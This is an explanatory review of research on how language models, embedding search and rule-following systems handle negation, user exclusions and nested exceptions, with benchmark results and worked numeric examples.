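There is similar evidence from much larger models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". When told not to think about the word, the models still represented it above baseline, but less strongly than when told to think about it. The Decoder's *According to Anthropic language models can perceive some of their own internal states* adds that in Opus 4.1 the representation faded in the final layers. A model can therefore represent an idea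 it was told to avoid without expressing it in its writing.

### How a model works out "not an amphibian"

The forbidden answer doesn't always appear in the request. "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" rules out "frog" without mentioning frogs. A model could handle this phrase in two main ways. In suppression, it favors animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it first forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of suitable animals such as dogs.

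*How Language Models Process Negation* tested both ideas on 648 pairs of prompts, using six base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) with roughly 7 billion parameters each. It measured accuracy, which is how often the right answer has a higher logit than the wrong one, and sensitivity, which is how often the negation shifts the gap between the two logits in the right direction. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 4 logits in the ordinary prompt and by 1 in the negated prompt. The model passes on sensitivity because the gap shrank, but fails on accuracy because it still wrongly answers "frog".

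| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated prompts, with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95% | 51% | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 94% | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| Qwen3 | 92% | 56% | 95% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 | 97% | 50% | 98% | 66% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96% | 45% | 95% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 | 96% | 54% | 98% | 69% |

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, since any movement in the right direction counts. But scores above 95% do show that these models are not simply ignoring the "not". The researchers traced its effect in detail in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

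1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". In Llama, a simple classifier could detect the negation there almost perfectly by layer 4.
2. Around layer 14 of Llama's 32, attention heads carry a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. For "not gas", the logit lens shows "solid" at this point, and for "not located near the ocean" it shows "inland".
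3. The same attention layers also lower the scores of words related to the original concept, though less often.
4. Feed-forward networks in later layers turn the negated representation into specific answers. After "operating systems that are not open source", one of their features favors "Windows".

The study found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and of suppression in more than 30%. The criterion was lenient, since one relevant word was enough for an example to count. Another language model searched for such words among the ten most strongly favored in each of nine layers.

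Other attention heads, which the researchers call shortcut heads, favor "frog" because of its association with "amphibian". In Llama, they are around layer 17. To disable these heads, the researchers let the last token attend only to itself and the first token in the prompt, which carries no useful information, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary prompts changed little.

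These gains are somewhat overstated because they come from the best layer for each model, which was chosen using the same prompts. Even then, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut heads can't be the whole explanation. The bias seems to develop early. Across saved versions of OLMo 2 from its initial training, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

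A larger model also seems to have a general representation of negation. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, tested Gemma 2 27B with nonsense words so that it could not rely on familiar associations. A small set of internal features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike. GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, scored close to chance on similar tasks.

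### Why confident answers are harder to reject

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, as the models answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Information from "not" reaches the end of the prompt mostly through other words, especially "the capital of", and very little gets there directly. At the end of the prompt, this information shifts the model's activations in much the same direction whatever the question. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model went back to the answer it gives without "not" in up to 49% of the cases it had previously got right.

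The shift changes three components:

- Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads take more information from "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- Certain neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, favor particular cities, such as "Paris".

These neurons promote mostly the same candidates regardless of the original answer, which may be why models keep returning to certain answers under negation, even when told to avoid them.

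All three components were still active when the model wrongly repeated its answer, but their effects were weaker. One attention head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the correction on 606 questions where the model had repeated itself. The model still repeated 95% of these answers when they removed what five heads took from words like "Spain", and 59% when they doubled the change in 256 neurons.

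In a separate test on questions the model had handled correctly, doubling the same change greatly reduced the probability of the original answer and slightly reduced that of the alternative. So these neurons also account for much of the suppression of the original answer, although Yoon and colleagues describe them mainly as promoting alternatives.

Confident answers could be harder to reject because negation lowers an answer's score by the same amount regardless of the model's confidence. Suppose negation lowers "Madrid" by 3 logits relative to "Paris". If "Madrid" was ahead by 2, the model now answers "Paris", but if it was ahead by 5, the model repeats "Madrid". The correction would have to grow with the model's confidence, and Yoon and colleagues base their training method on that idea.

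However, the researchers have not shown where the extra confidence comes from. If failures came from stronger retrieval, the attention heads that read "Spain" should have supported "Madrid" more strongly when the model failed. Three of the four models showed no clear difference, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in failures.

### Do people process negation differently?

Yoon and colleagues argue that a key source of these failures is that models process negation differently from people. They cite psychological studies from the 1970s onward which propose that people first understand a statement without its negation, then use that meaning to work out what to exclude. If so, knowing that Madrid is the capital should help a person reject it, but the models repeat "Madrid" more often when they are more confident in it.

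But the human evidence is less settled than this contrast suggests. *How Language Models Process Negation* cites neuroscience research to argue that people construct a representation of the negated phrase, much as its models do. Both papers cite the same 2024 brain study by Zuanazzi and colleagues, whose title says that negation "mitigates rather than inverts" the brain's representations of adjectives. Neither paper tested people on the questions it gave its models. They establish how the models behave, but the contrast with people remains a hypothesis.

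### Where the explanations conflict

| | Rana | *How Language Models Process Negation* | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, base versions | Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned |
| Task | Avoid a named word | Complete "not an amphibian" | Answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Is the forbidden answer in the prompt? | Yes | No | No |
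| Why the model fails | Suppression is too weak or absent, or the ban primes the word | Shortcut heads override a working negation | The correction is too weak, or favors the forbidden answer |

All three studies describe a competition in the middle and later layers between the original answer and the effect of the negation. Rana's semantic pressure and Yoon and colleagues' measure of confidence are closely related measures, and both predict failure.

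The studies disagree most about attention. In Rana's model, late attention lowers the score of the forbidden word, but *How Language Models Process Negation* finds that disabling late attention improves the answers. The findings may be compatible, because the shortcut heads in Llama are around the middle of the model and Rana's effect is in the last few layers. The base models also had not been trained to follow instructions, and such training could change what attention does. No one has yet run both analyses on the same model and prompts.

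Studies also disagree about how much suppression occurs, but here their methods may explain the difference. *How Language Models Process Negation* looks for layers that actively lower the scores of related words. Yoon and colleagues find heads that stop retrieving the original answer. This would leave little trace in a list of words with lowered scores, so a method that looks only for such words could underestimate suppression.

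### What single-word tests leave out

"No peanuts" names the forbidden item, so it resembles Rana's task, and priming is possible. "No nuts" resembles the amphibian task, because the agent has to realize that satay sauce is ruled out although the user never mentioned it. A finding about one request may not hold for the other.

The measurements also assume that writing a forbidden word is a violation, which is often untrue for agents. An agent that removes peanuts from a dish may have to write `remove_ingredient("peanuts")`. Rana's test would count this as a violation, although it is what the user wanted. Whether an agent has violated the request depends on what the word does in the tool call.

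An agent also has more chances to get things right than the models in these three studies. It may reason before it acts, choose from a menu with many acceptable dishes, and check the cart before paying. The models in the studies had to answer directly, usually in a word or short phrase, and the detailed analyses cover models of at most 12 billion parameters. However, an agent's context can also favor the forbidden word in ways these tests don't include. A usual order full of colas might make "cola" a very likely next word in a tool call, much as "Paris" is after "The capital of France is". This is a guess based on Rana's curve, which comes from a single model.

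### Do trained habits resist instructions too?

Users also forbid things that aren't single words, such as bullet points. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests in English and Chinese that go against what models usually learn from their developers' example answers. The researchers call a model's tendency to stick to these habits "cognitive inertia". The eight types of request include questions with no correct option and requests for deliberate spelling mistakes or code without comments.

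OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored highest overall on the English requests, at 76%. GPT-5 scored 74%, Claude 4 Opus 67% and GPT-4.1 50%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The researchers compare the requests to IQ test questions and don't present them as typical of real use.

Only two of the eight types are mainly prohibitions. One forbids comments in code. The other forbids familiar layouts, as in a request for ten pieces of fitness advice without lists or separate paragraphs. The scores on the two are very different:

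| Model | Code without comments | Unusual layout |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 83% | 68% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 84% | 73% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 80% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 80% | 58% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 85% | 22% |

This gap could arise because models have a stronger habit of using lists than of writing comments, which would fit the idea of semantic pressure. But *Inverse IFEval* doesn't measure how often each model uses lists or comments when they aren't forbidden. One of its coding requests asks for a single database command, which a model might well write without a comment anyway. The layout requests may also be harder because ten pieces of advice are awkward to write without any list or paragraph break.

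Overall scores support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps, but the benefit depends heavily on the type of request. With reasoning, Qwen3 235B did far better on requests for unusual layouts but slightly worse on requests for code without comments. Its score fell from 35% to 6% on questions with no correct option, where the model should point out the problem.

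## Can a search leave out what the user excluded?

Searches that compare meanings often return what the user asked to leave out. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) gave 3,452 queries such as "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport" to four embedding models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The excluded document appeared among the top five results for 73% to 89% of the queries. Much of the problem comes from the exclusion phrase, which adds the name of the unwanted thing to the search.

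### Why naming a thing pulls it in

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the meaning of a text. An embedding model converts every document into a vector in advance and converts each query when it arrives. The search then returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Similarity is often measured with the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Because texts about the same subject get similar vectors, a search for "pasta" can find a page that mentions spaghetti but never uses the word "pasta".

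Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for pasta recipes and the second for cheese. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for cheese. In this example, with made-up values, tomato spaghetti is (0.8, 0) and macaroni cheese is (0.8, 0.6). The query "pasta recipes without cheese" mentions both subjects, so a model that doesn't account for "without" might represent it as (0.8, 0.6). Tomato spaghetti then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.64 and macaroni cheese scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00, so the search ranks the excluded dish first.

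| How the query treats cheese | Query vector | Tomato spaghetti | Macaroni cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| As something wanted | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| As irrelevant | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| As something unwanted | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Ignoring cheese only produces a tie, because both dishes match "pasta" equally well. The query needs a negative number for cheese to rank macaroni cheese lower.

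Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that the usual training gives a model no reason to represent what a caption excludes. They studied image search, where a model learns partly by moving each caption's vector towards the vectors of matching images. Images that match "a cat without a dog" contain no dog, so their value for "dog" is zero, and the caption's value for "dog" adds nothing to the match. Because the caption's vector has a fixed length, a nonzero value for "dog" would leave less for "cat", so the model does best by setting it to zero. The argument assumes that every concept has an independent direction, which is only roughly true of real models.

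They conclude that the failure is inherent in using a single vector. That seems too strong, because the single vector (0.8, −0.6) in the table above works. Their argument is better evidence about what training tends to produce. Their remedy is a separate score that detects the unwanted concept in each image and lowers that image's rank. This raised the ranking score of CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used image search model, from 63 to 83 out of 100 on a test in which the unwanted images also contain the wanted object.

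### ExcluIR: exclusions in the query

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the 3,452 queries in *ExcluIR* from pairs of related documents in an existing question-answering dataset. ChatGPT wrote a query relevant to both documents, revised it to exclude information from one of them, and rephrased it to sound more natural. Seventeen workers then corrected or discarded queries. In one example, the user wants a film starring Paul Walker other than "Noel". The wanted document is Walker's biography, and the excluded one is the page about "Noel".

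A retriever (the part of a system that finds documents) succeeds if it ranks the wanted document above the excluded one. Random ordering scores 50%, and Zhang and colleagues put human performance at 100%. This ranking test is lenient for an agent, because the retriever still succeeds when the excluded document comes second. Kim, Myung and Han count a violation whenever the excluded document is in the top five, which better matches what an agent would read.

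Petcu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the ExcluIR queries by type of negation, and it classed 2,820 of them (more than 81%) as exclusion. Retrievers did about equally well on these queries and the rest, but on the researchers' own synthetic data, exclusion was significantly harder than other types of negation.

The labels probably explain the conflict. When Petcu and colleagues read the ExcluIR queries in the other classes, they found exclusions worded differently, such as a question about a gymnastics academy "while avoiding any mention" of one man's role in it. Comparing the classes in ExcluIR therefore can't show whether exclusion is harder, because the other classes contain exclusions too. The synthetic data does allow that comparison, but people got only about 66% of its pairs right, so some of the difficulty may come from faulty examples.

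### NevIR: negations in the documents

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) starts from 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ in a negation. In one pair, the first paragraph says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that steel replaced it there too. Crowdworkers wrote one query for each paragraph. For this pair, they asked which countries did not replace nickel and which did. They could not use any word that appeared in only one of the paragraphs, which made it hard to find the right paragraph by matching words.

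A retriever scores only if it gets both queries in a pair right. Three people each tried ten of the pairs and made no mistakes.

Both benchmarks compare several kinds of retriever:

- Keyword search counts the words that a query and a document share, giving more weight to rare ones.
- A bi-encoder makes one vector for the query and one for the document, as in the pasta example.
- A late-interaction model makes a vector for each token, matches every query token to the most similar document token, and adds up these best matches.
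- A cross-encoder reads the query and the document together. This is slow, so systems mostly use it to reorder a short list from a faster search.
- A language-model reranker is a general model that reads several documents and puts them in order.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the NevIR tests and added newer models. The table shows scores for the standard keyword-search methods and the best score for each of the other kinds of search. It excludes models trained on either benchmark's own examples.

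| Kind of retriever | ExcluIR, 2024 (chance: 50%) | NevIR, 2023 (chance: 25%) | NevIR, 2025 (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 53% (BM25) | 2% (TF-IDF) | 2% (TF-IDF) |
| Bi-encoder | 69% (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 11% (multi-qa-mpnet) | 39% (GritLM-7B) |
| Late interaction | 60% (ColBERT) | 20% (ColBERTv1) | 20% (ColBERTv1) |
| Cross-encoder | 71% (MonoT5-large) | 51% (MonoT5-3B) | 65% (Jina reranker v2) |
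| Language-model reranker | – | – | 77% (o3-mini) |

Many retrievers score below chance on NevIR because they prefer the same paragraph for both queries. Weller and colleagues found that bi-encoders gave the two paragraphs nearly identical vectors. When all vectors have length 1, a query's scores for two documents can't differ by more than the distance between the documents' vectors, so a small error in the query's vector can change which document ranks first. Zhang and colleagues go further and try to prove that bi-encoders must fail on similar documents, but their proof contradicts itself by assuming both that the documents are nearly identical and that some query scores them very differently.

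ColBERT has a different weakness, which shows in one ExcluIR query that excludes the band the Decemberists. The band's name strongly matches the unwanted document and raises its score, while the word expressing the exclusion matches nothing in that document.

The two benchmarks seem to test different skills. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained four kinds of retriever on one benchmark, only the cross-encoder improved on the other.

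### Results from late 2026

Newer embedding models still have the problem. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, reversed one claim in each of many documents. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the edited version 58% of the time and a recent Jina model did so 56% of the time, both close to chance. BM25 favored the original in 84% of these pairs, possibly because the edits removed some of the words it was counting. The queries were general topics that did not specify which claim was right, so this result doesn't show that BM25 understands negation.

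Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, placed the NevIR paragraphs in realistic lists of search results. A hybrid search that combined embeddings with keyword matching got both queries in a pair right 10.8% of the time. Reordering its top 20 results raised this to 43.4% with BGE, a cross-encoder, and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B using reasoning. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table above, because the lists also contain other passages and the hybrid ranking breaks ties.

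Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the passage explicitly satisfied the query. For 21% of the queries, it gave a 4 to both the right paragraph and its opposite. It was also slow. Reordering took about six and a half hours on one graphics card, while BGE took about six minutes for a somewhat different workload.

A ranker can also order pairs correctly more often and still make the search worse. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker only on the pairs, and it ordered 57% of them correctly, against 52% for the hybrid search. But it moved the right paragraph from an average position of 4 to 92, where an agent would probably never see it.

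### How E-SENS penalizes the excluded thing

E-SENS changes the ranking without retraining the embedding model or converting the documents again. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini extracts a "trap query" that names only the excluded thing. For the airport example, this is "Dayton International Airport".
2. The embedding model scores the documents against the original query and, separately, against the trap query.
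3. The method rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, then calculates S(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, q_trap), where d is a document, q is the original query and β sets the strength of the penalty.
4. It sorts the documents by the new score.

In the pasta illustration, the trap query "cheese" is (0, 1), which scores 0 for tomato spaghetti and 0.6 for macaroni cheese. Without the rescaling, a β of 0.7 gives tomato spaghetti 0.64 − 0 = 0.64 and macaroni cheese 1.00 − 0.42 = 0.58, so tomato spaghetti now ranks first. The subtraction has the same effect as searching with the vector (0.8, −0.1), whose second number, for cheese, is negative in a way that training tends not to produce.

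Kim, Myung and Han measure recall, the share of queries for which the wanted document is in the top results, alongside the violation rate. These are the top-five results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small:

| Method | Recall | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original query, no penalty | 93.8% | 87.9% |
| β = 0.3 | 93.7% | 54.3% |
| β = 0.5 | 92.5% | 23.9% |
| β = 0.7 | 90.5% | 7.9% |
| β = 1.0 | 79.9% | 3.6% |
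| Query rewritten without the exclusion, no penalty | 92.7% | 30.1% |

A moderate penalty removes most violations and lowers recall only slightly, and the other three embedding models show the same pattern. At full strength, the penalty also removes many documents the user wants. Some of these mention the excluded thing in passing, such as a film page that lists an excluded actor. Others are about something closely related to it, so their vectors are similar.

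Rewriting the query to drop the exclusion phrase and request only the wanted thing cuts violations from 88% to 30%, even with no penalty (last row). The penalty has to be fairly strong, with a β of about 0.5, to produce fewer violations than this simple rewrite.

The right strength also depends on the collection. On 323 "not" questions from another dataset, a β of 0.7 still left the unwanted passage in the top five 74% of the time, compared with 89% for rewriting alone. That collection has only 646 passages, so there may be little else to fill the top five. Kim, Myung and Han show results across the whole range of β and don't recommend a single value.

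*NSFL* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to NevIR, doubling a document's score for the negated query and subtracting its score for the positive version. This raised accuracy on the pairs by 19 to 25 percentage points. NevIR supplies the positive version of each query, but an agent would have to write its own.

### What reaches the agent

If an agent runs an embedding search for "pasta recipes without cheese", it will probably get some recipes with cheese. Their text then enters the agent's context, the material the model reads before its next step, and a later step has to remove those recipes. Kim, Myung and Han warn that a highly ranked document about the excluded thing can influence what a model writes, though they tested only the search, not the resulting answers.

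How strongly a search should penalize excluded ingredients depends on how the agent uses the results. An agent that reads the ingredients of every result can use a mild penalty to protect recall, since it can discard an unwanted recipe later but can't recover one that the search never returned. An agent that acts on the first result needs a stronger penalty to avoid violations.

Removing excluded results after the search can also leave too few. ExcluIR has one excluded document per query, but a ban on cheese might rule out half the pasta recipes on a website. If the agent fetches five recipes and four contain cheese, it has one left to offer, so it needs to fetch more than it plans to show.

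### Searching with an explicit "exclude" field

Some catalogs let the agent state an exclusion separately from the search text:

`search_recipes(query="pasta", exclude_ingredients=["cheese"])`

The software then removes every recipe with a matching ingredient label before it returns any results. This is the set subtraction A \ E that the user asked for. There is no β to choose, and a correctly labelled macaroni cheese is removed however well it matches "pasta".

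However, the filter depends on its labels. If nobody has labelled Parmesan as a cheese, a search that excludes cheese will still return recipes with Parmesan. The agent also has to fill in the exclusion field, because a search without it still looks valid, as does a lunch order that omits the peanut instruction.

A filter on ingredients is also more precise than an older approach, keyword search with a NOT operator. Searching for "pasta NOT cheese" would remove a recipe that says "no cheese needed", even though the user wants that recipe. Zhang and colleagues note that keyword methods handle subtle or conditional exclusions poorly. Ingredient filters have trouble with conditions too. To handle "no cheese unless it's vegan", they need either a label for vegan cheese or a model that reads the recipes.

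None of these studies compares an exclude field with an embedding penalty on the same requests. But the E-SENS results suggest that the agent should put "cheese" in the exclude field and keep it out of the search text, where it would bring up recipes with cheese. If the catalog has no such field, the agent can search for "pasta recipes", fetch extra results and check each ingredient list itself.

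## Can models apply a rule that has exceptions?

Several models from 2026 apply a short rule with nested exceptions almost without error when the rule and the facts are clearly laid out. They do much worse when the rule is part of a long policy, because they also have to work out which exception belongs to which rule and whether its condition is met.

### An exception to an exception

"No cheese unless it's vegan" has one exception. Laws, contracts and company policies often add an exception to the exception. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law of this kind, which sets conditions for joining a spacecraft crew. One of its requirements, flight readiness, has four parts:

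- Applicants need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt.
- Orbital missions cancel the age exemption.
- Applicants with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

The first three parts have the form "A is required, unless B, unless C", and the last adds an override, D. Here A means having the hours and the licence, B being 60 or over, C applying for an orbital mission, and D having 1,000 hours. An applicant passes if this formula is true:

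A or (B and not C) or D

| Age | Flight hours | Licence | Mission | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 600 | Yes | Orbital | Yes | Meets the basic requirement |
| 35 | 600 | No | Suborbital | No | Has no licence and no exemption |
| 62 | 100 | No | Suborbital | Yes | Age exemption applies |
| 62 | 100 | No | Orbital | No | Orbital mission cancels the age exemption |
| 60 | 999 | Yes | Orbital | Yes | Meets the basic requirement |
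| 25 | 1,500 | No | Suborbital | Yes | Has over 1,000 hours |
| 62 | 1,200 | No | Orbital | Yes | Has over 1,000 hours |

The 60-year-old with a licence is easy to get wrong. The orbital mission cancels the age exemption, but this applicant never needed it.

Logicians call such rules defeasible, because a new fact can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable without it. A 62-year-old with 100 hours passes for a suborbital mission but fails if the mission is changed to an orbital one. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more. Reiter's default logic of 1980 and Nute's later defeasible logic were designed for rules with exceptions. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses a common notation for them: if x fits the description and x is not "abnormal", then the rule applies to x. In the spacecraft law, "abnormal" would mean (B and not C) or D.

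### The spacecraft test

The full benchmark has 225 scenarios: 68 about the spacecraft law, 58 about an invented construction insurance policy, and 99 about two real requirements for British citizenship. Each model received the rules as text, the applicant's details as labelled fields, and a plain instruction to decide whether the applicant met the requirement. Simpson and colleagues usually ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer.

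Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios, which offer several ways to qualify but don't nest exceptions so deeply. The spacecraft law separated them:

| Model | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
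| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | Not retested |

All the errors in March were wrongful rejections. Simpson and colleagues describe two patterns. In exemption anchoring, when an applicant fails the main requirement, the model discounts a separate route that would qualify them. In exception chain collapse, it combines the levels of the rule incorrectly. For example, both Claude models always rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, perhaps because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it also depended on age.

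Opus 4.6 also always rejected the 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence. Exemption anchoring can't explain this error, since the applicant meets the main requirement. The model may have treated losing the age exemption as failing altogether. Terms like "exemption anchoring" describe patterns in the answers, and the study did not examine the models' internals to find a cause.

Simpson and colleagues then ran Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and it got all 70 answers wrong. If it had more than about a 4.2% chance of success on each try, the chance of 70 failures in a row would be below 5%. Taking a vote across several answers would therefore not have helped. The failures may have been slightly less uniform than this suggests, because in the results for individual scenarios, Opus 4.6 got one of three answers right on the 25-year-old with 1,500 hours.

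The researchers wrote 20 of the 68 scenarios to find more failures after seeing where models had failed, so the 90% score is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 misapplies rules in general.

### A prompt that traded one error for another

Warning a model about exceptions can make it less accurate. Simpson and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing models to evaluate each exemption independently and watch for chains of exceptions. With this prompt, Opus 4.6's wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but its wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, so its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. GPT-5.4 went from no mistakes to one.

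Opus 4.6 now accepted applicants with 499 flight hours, applicants on orbital missions who relied on the age exemption, and even applicants with expired medical certificates. The warning seems to have made it more willing to approve people generally, rather than better at following the exceptions. This result comes from only one prompt. The researchers plan to test others, including one that asks the model to evaluate each route separately before combining the results, but had not done so by July 2026.

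### The same model name a month later

In April 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly with the original prompt. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March, now got all of them right, along with 16 new ones. Neither model's name had changed, and Simpson and colleagues found no announcement of an update.

Sonnet 4.6's drop from 62 to 60 could easily be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the change in Opus 4.6, which had just failed these scenarios 70 times in a row. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models were changed without notice, but a difference in their testing software could also be the cause. They had already raised GPT-5.3's score on one set of 11 scenarios from 3 to 7 after finding that the software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4's reasoning settings because they couldn't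 reproduce it.

Whatever the cause, a developer who tested an agent on its rules in March could not have relied on the same result in April.

### Letting a solver apply the rules

Simpson and colleagues propose taking the final decision away from the language model. All three work for Aethis and are testing its product, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

In their system, a language model reads the source text and writes the rules in a restricted programming language. Software converts these rules into logical formulas like the one for flight readiness, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver evaluates them for each applicant. This type of solver can handle conditions on numbers as well as true-or-false statements. The same rules and facts always produce the same answer. Exemption anchoring can't occur at this step, because "A or D" is true whenever D is true, even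 if the applicant fails A.

The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy in practice. It ran the hand-written rules that the benchmark uses to define the correct answers, so any score below 100% would have meant a software fault. Simpson and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the application of the rules. If a language model writes the rules and leaves out an exception, the engine will apply the wrong rule every time.

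LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, provides a better test. Here the company's system wrote the rules from each task's description, and Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case for the solver. The researchers compared this with models that answered the questions directly:

| System | Correct answers out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Solver, with facts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 900 (95%) |
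| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (93%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (92%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (63%) |

GPT-5.4's low score mostly comes from the format of the prompt. On one task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" to nearly everything when the prompt included worked examples. Without the examples, its score on that task rose from 83 to 143 out of 154.

The solver's advantage over the two Claude models is statistically significant across all nine tasks, but it depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked three because the rules had several parts, which suits a solver, and drew the other six at random. On those six alone, the difference from either Claude model was not significant. The largest gain was on a loan contract task, where the solver got all 27 cases right and Sonnet 4.6 got 16, but Opus 4.7 got 26 without a solver. The researchers also refined their rules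 for the three chosen tasks with the whole test set available, which could have favored their system.

### Exceptions in a long policy

Real policies usually contain many rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, each with a policy, and asked them to list every rule the chatbot had broken. In the basic version, the policy has about 16 rules, and a model can check each one separately. The next version adds about 13 rules that affect the others. Some are exceptions, which waive a rule in certain circumstances and may replace it with a different standard. The rest are conditions that make a rule stricter.

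GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with independent rules and 35.3% of cases with exceptions and conditions. The rate fell to 12.9% when the policies were also rewritten in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory system.

The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% doesn't show how much harder exceptions are, because a longer policy also gives a model more chances to slip. Suppose GPT-5.5 judged every rule independently with the same accuracy, a. With an average of 16.1 rules, an exact list 54.0% of the time requires a^16.1 = 0.54, so a is about 96.2%. The second version has 28.7 rules on average, and 0.962^28.7 is about 0.33. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than that. Here is the same rough calculation for some of the other models:

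| Model | Exact list, independent rules | Exact list, with exceptions and conditions | Prediction from the number of rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 35% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 30% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 19% | 32% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 did clearly worse than expected from the number of rules. The rules are not equally hard, although the calculation treats them as if they were. For most models, exceptions were the largest source of errors in the second version, even though they made up only about a fifth of the rules.

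In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time and gave it the parts of the policy relevant to that rule. Its combined answers were exactly right in 51.5% of cases with exceptions and conditions and 47.8% of cases without them, so the drop disappeared. GPT-5.5 seems able to apply an exception when it sits next to the rule it modifies, but connecting the two in a long document is harder.

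These percentages also depend on how accurate the answer key is. Language models wrote the policies and decided which rules each conversation broke, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with them more than 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match every label in about 75% of cases. Nobody measured how well people do on the task.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, found a similar problem in real laws and company policies. They asked models to convert each text into a tree showing which clause overrides which. The models were fairly good at quoting relevant passages but often attached them to the wrong part of the rule. For these connections, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 out of 1 on rules without exceptions, 0.18 on rules with one level of exception, and 0.07 on rules with exceptions to exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2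 did better on this last group.

The scoring was strict, since a connection counted only if the model also identified the right words in the text. Even trained annotators initially agreed on the full pattern of exceptions only 66% of the time. The steep fall at the second level of exceptions is therefore more informative than the low scores.

### Ignored, triggered by mistake, or reversed

A model can ignore an exception or apply it in the wrong case. If a user requests "vegetarian for everyone except Priya", the first error gives Priya a vegetarian meal she didn't need, and the second might give Tom meat. Chen and colleagues call the first error "silent scope omission" because the output looks compliant and fails only in the unusual case. The spacecraft rejections in March are examples of silent scope omission.

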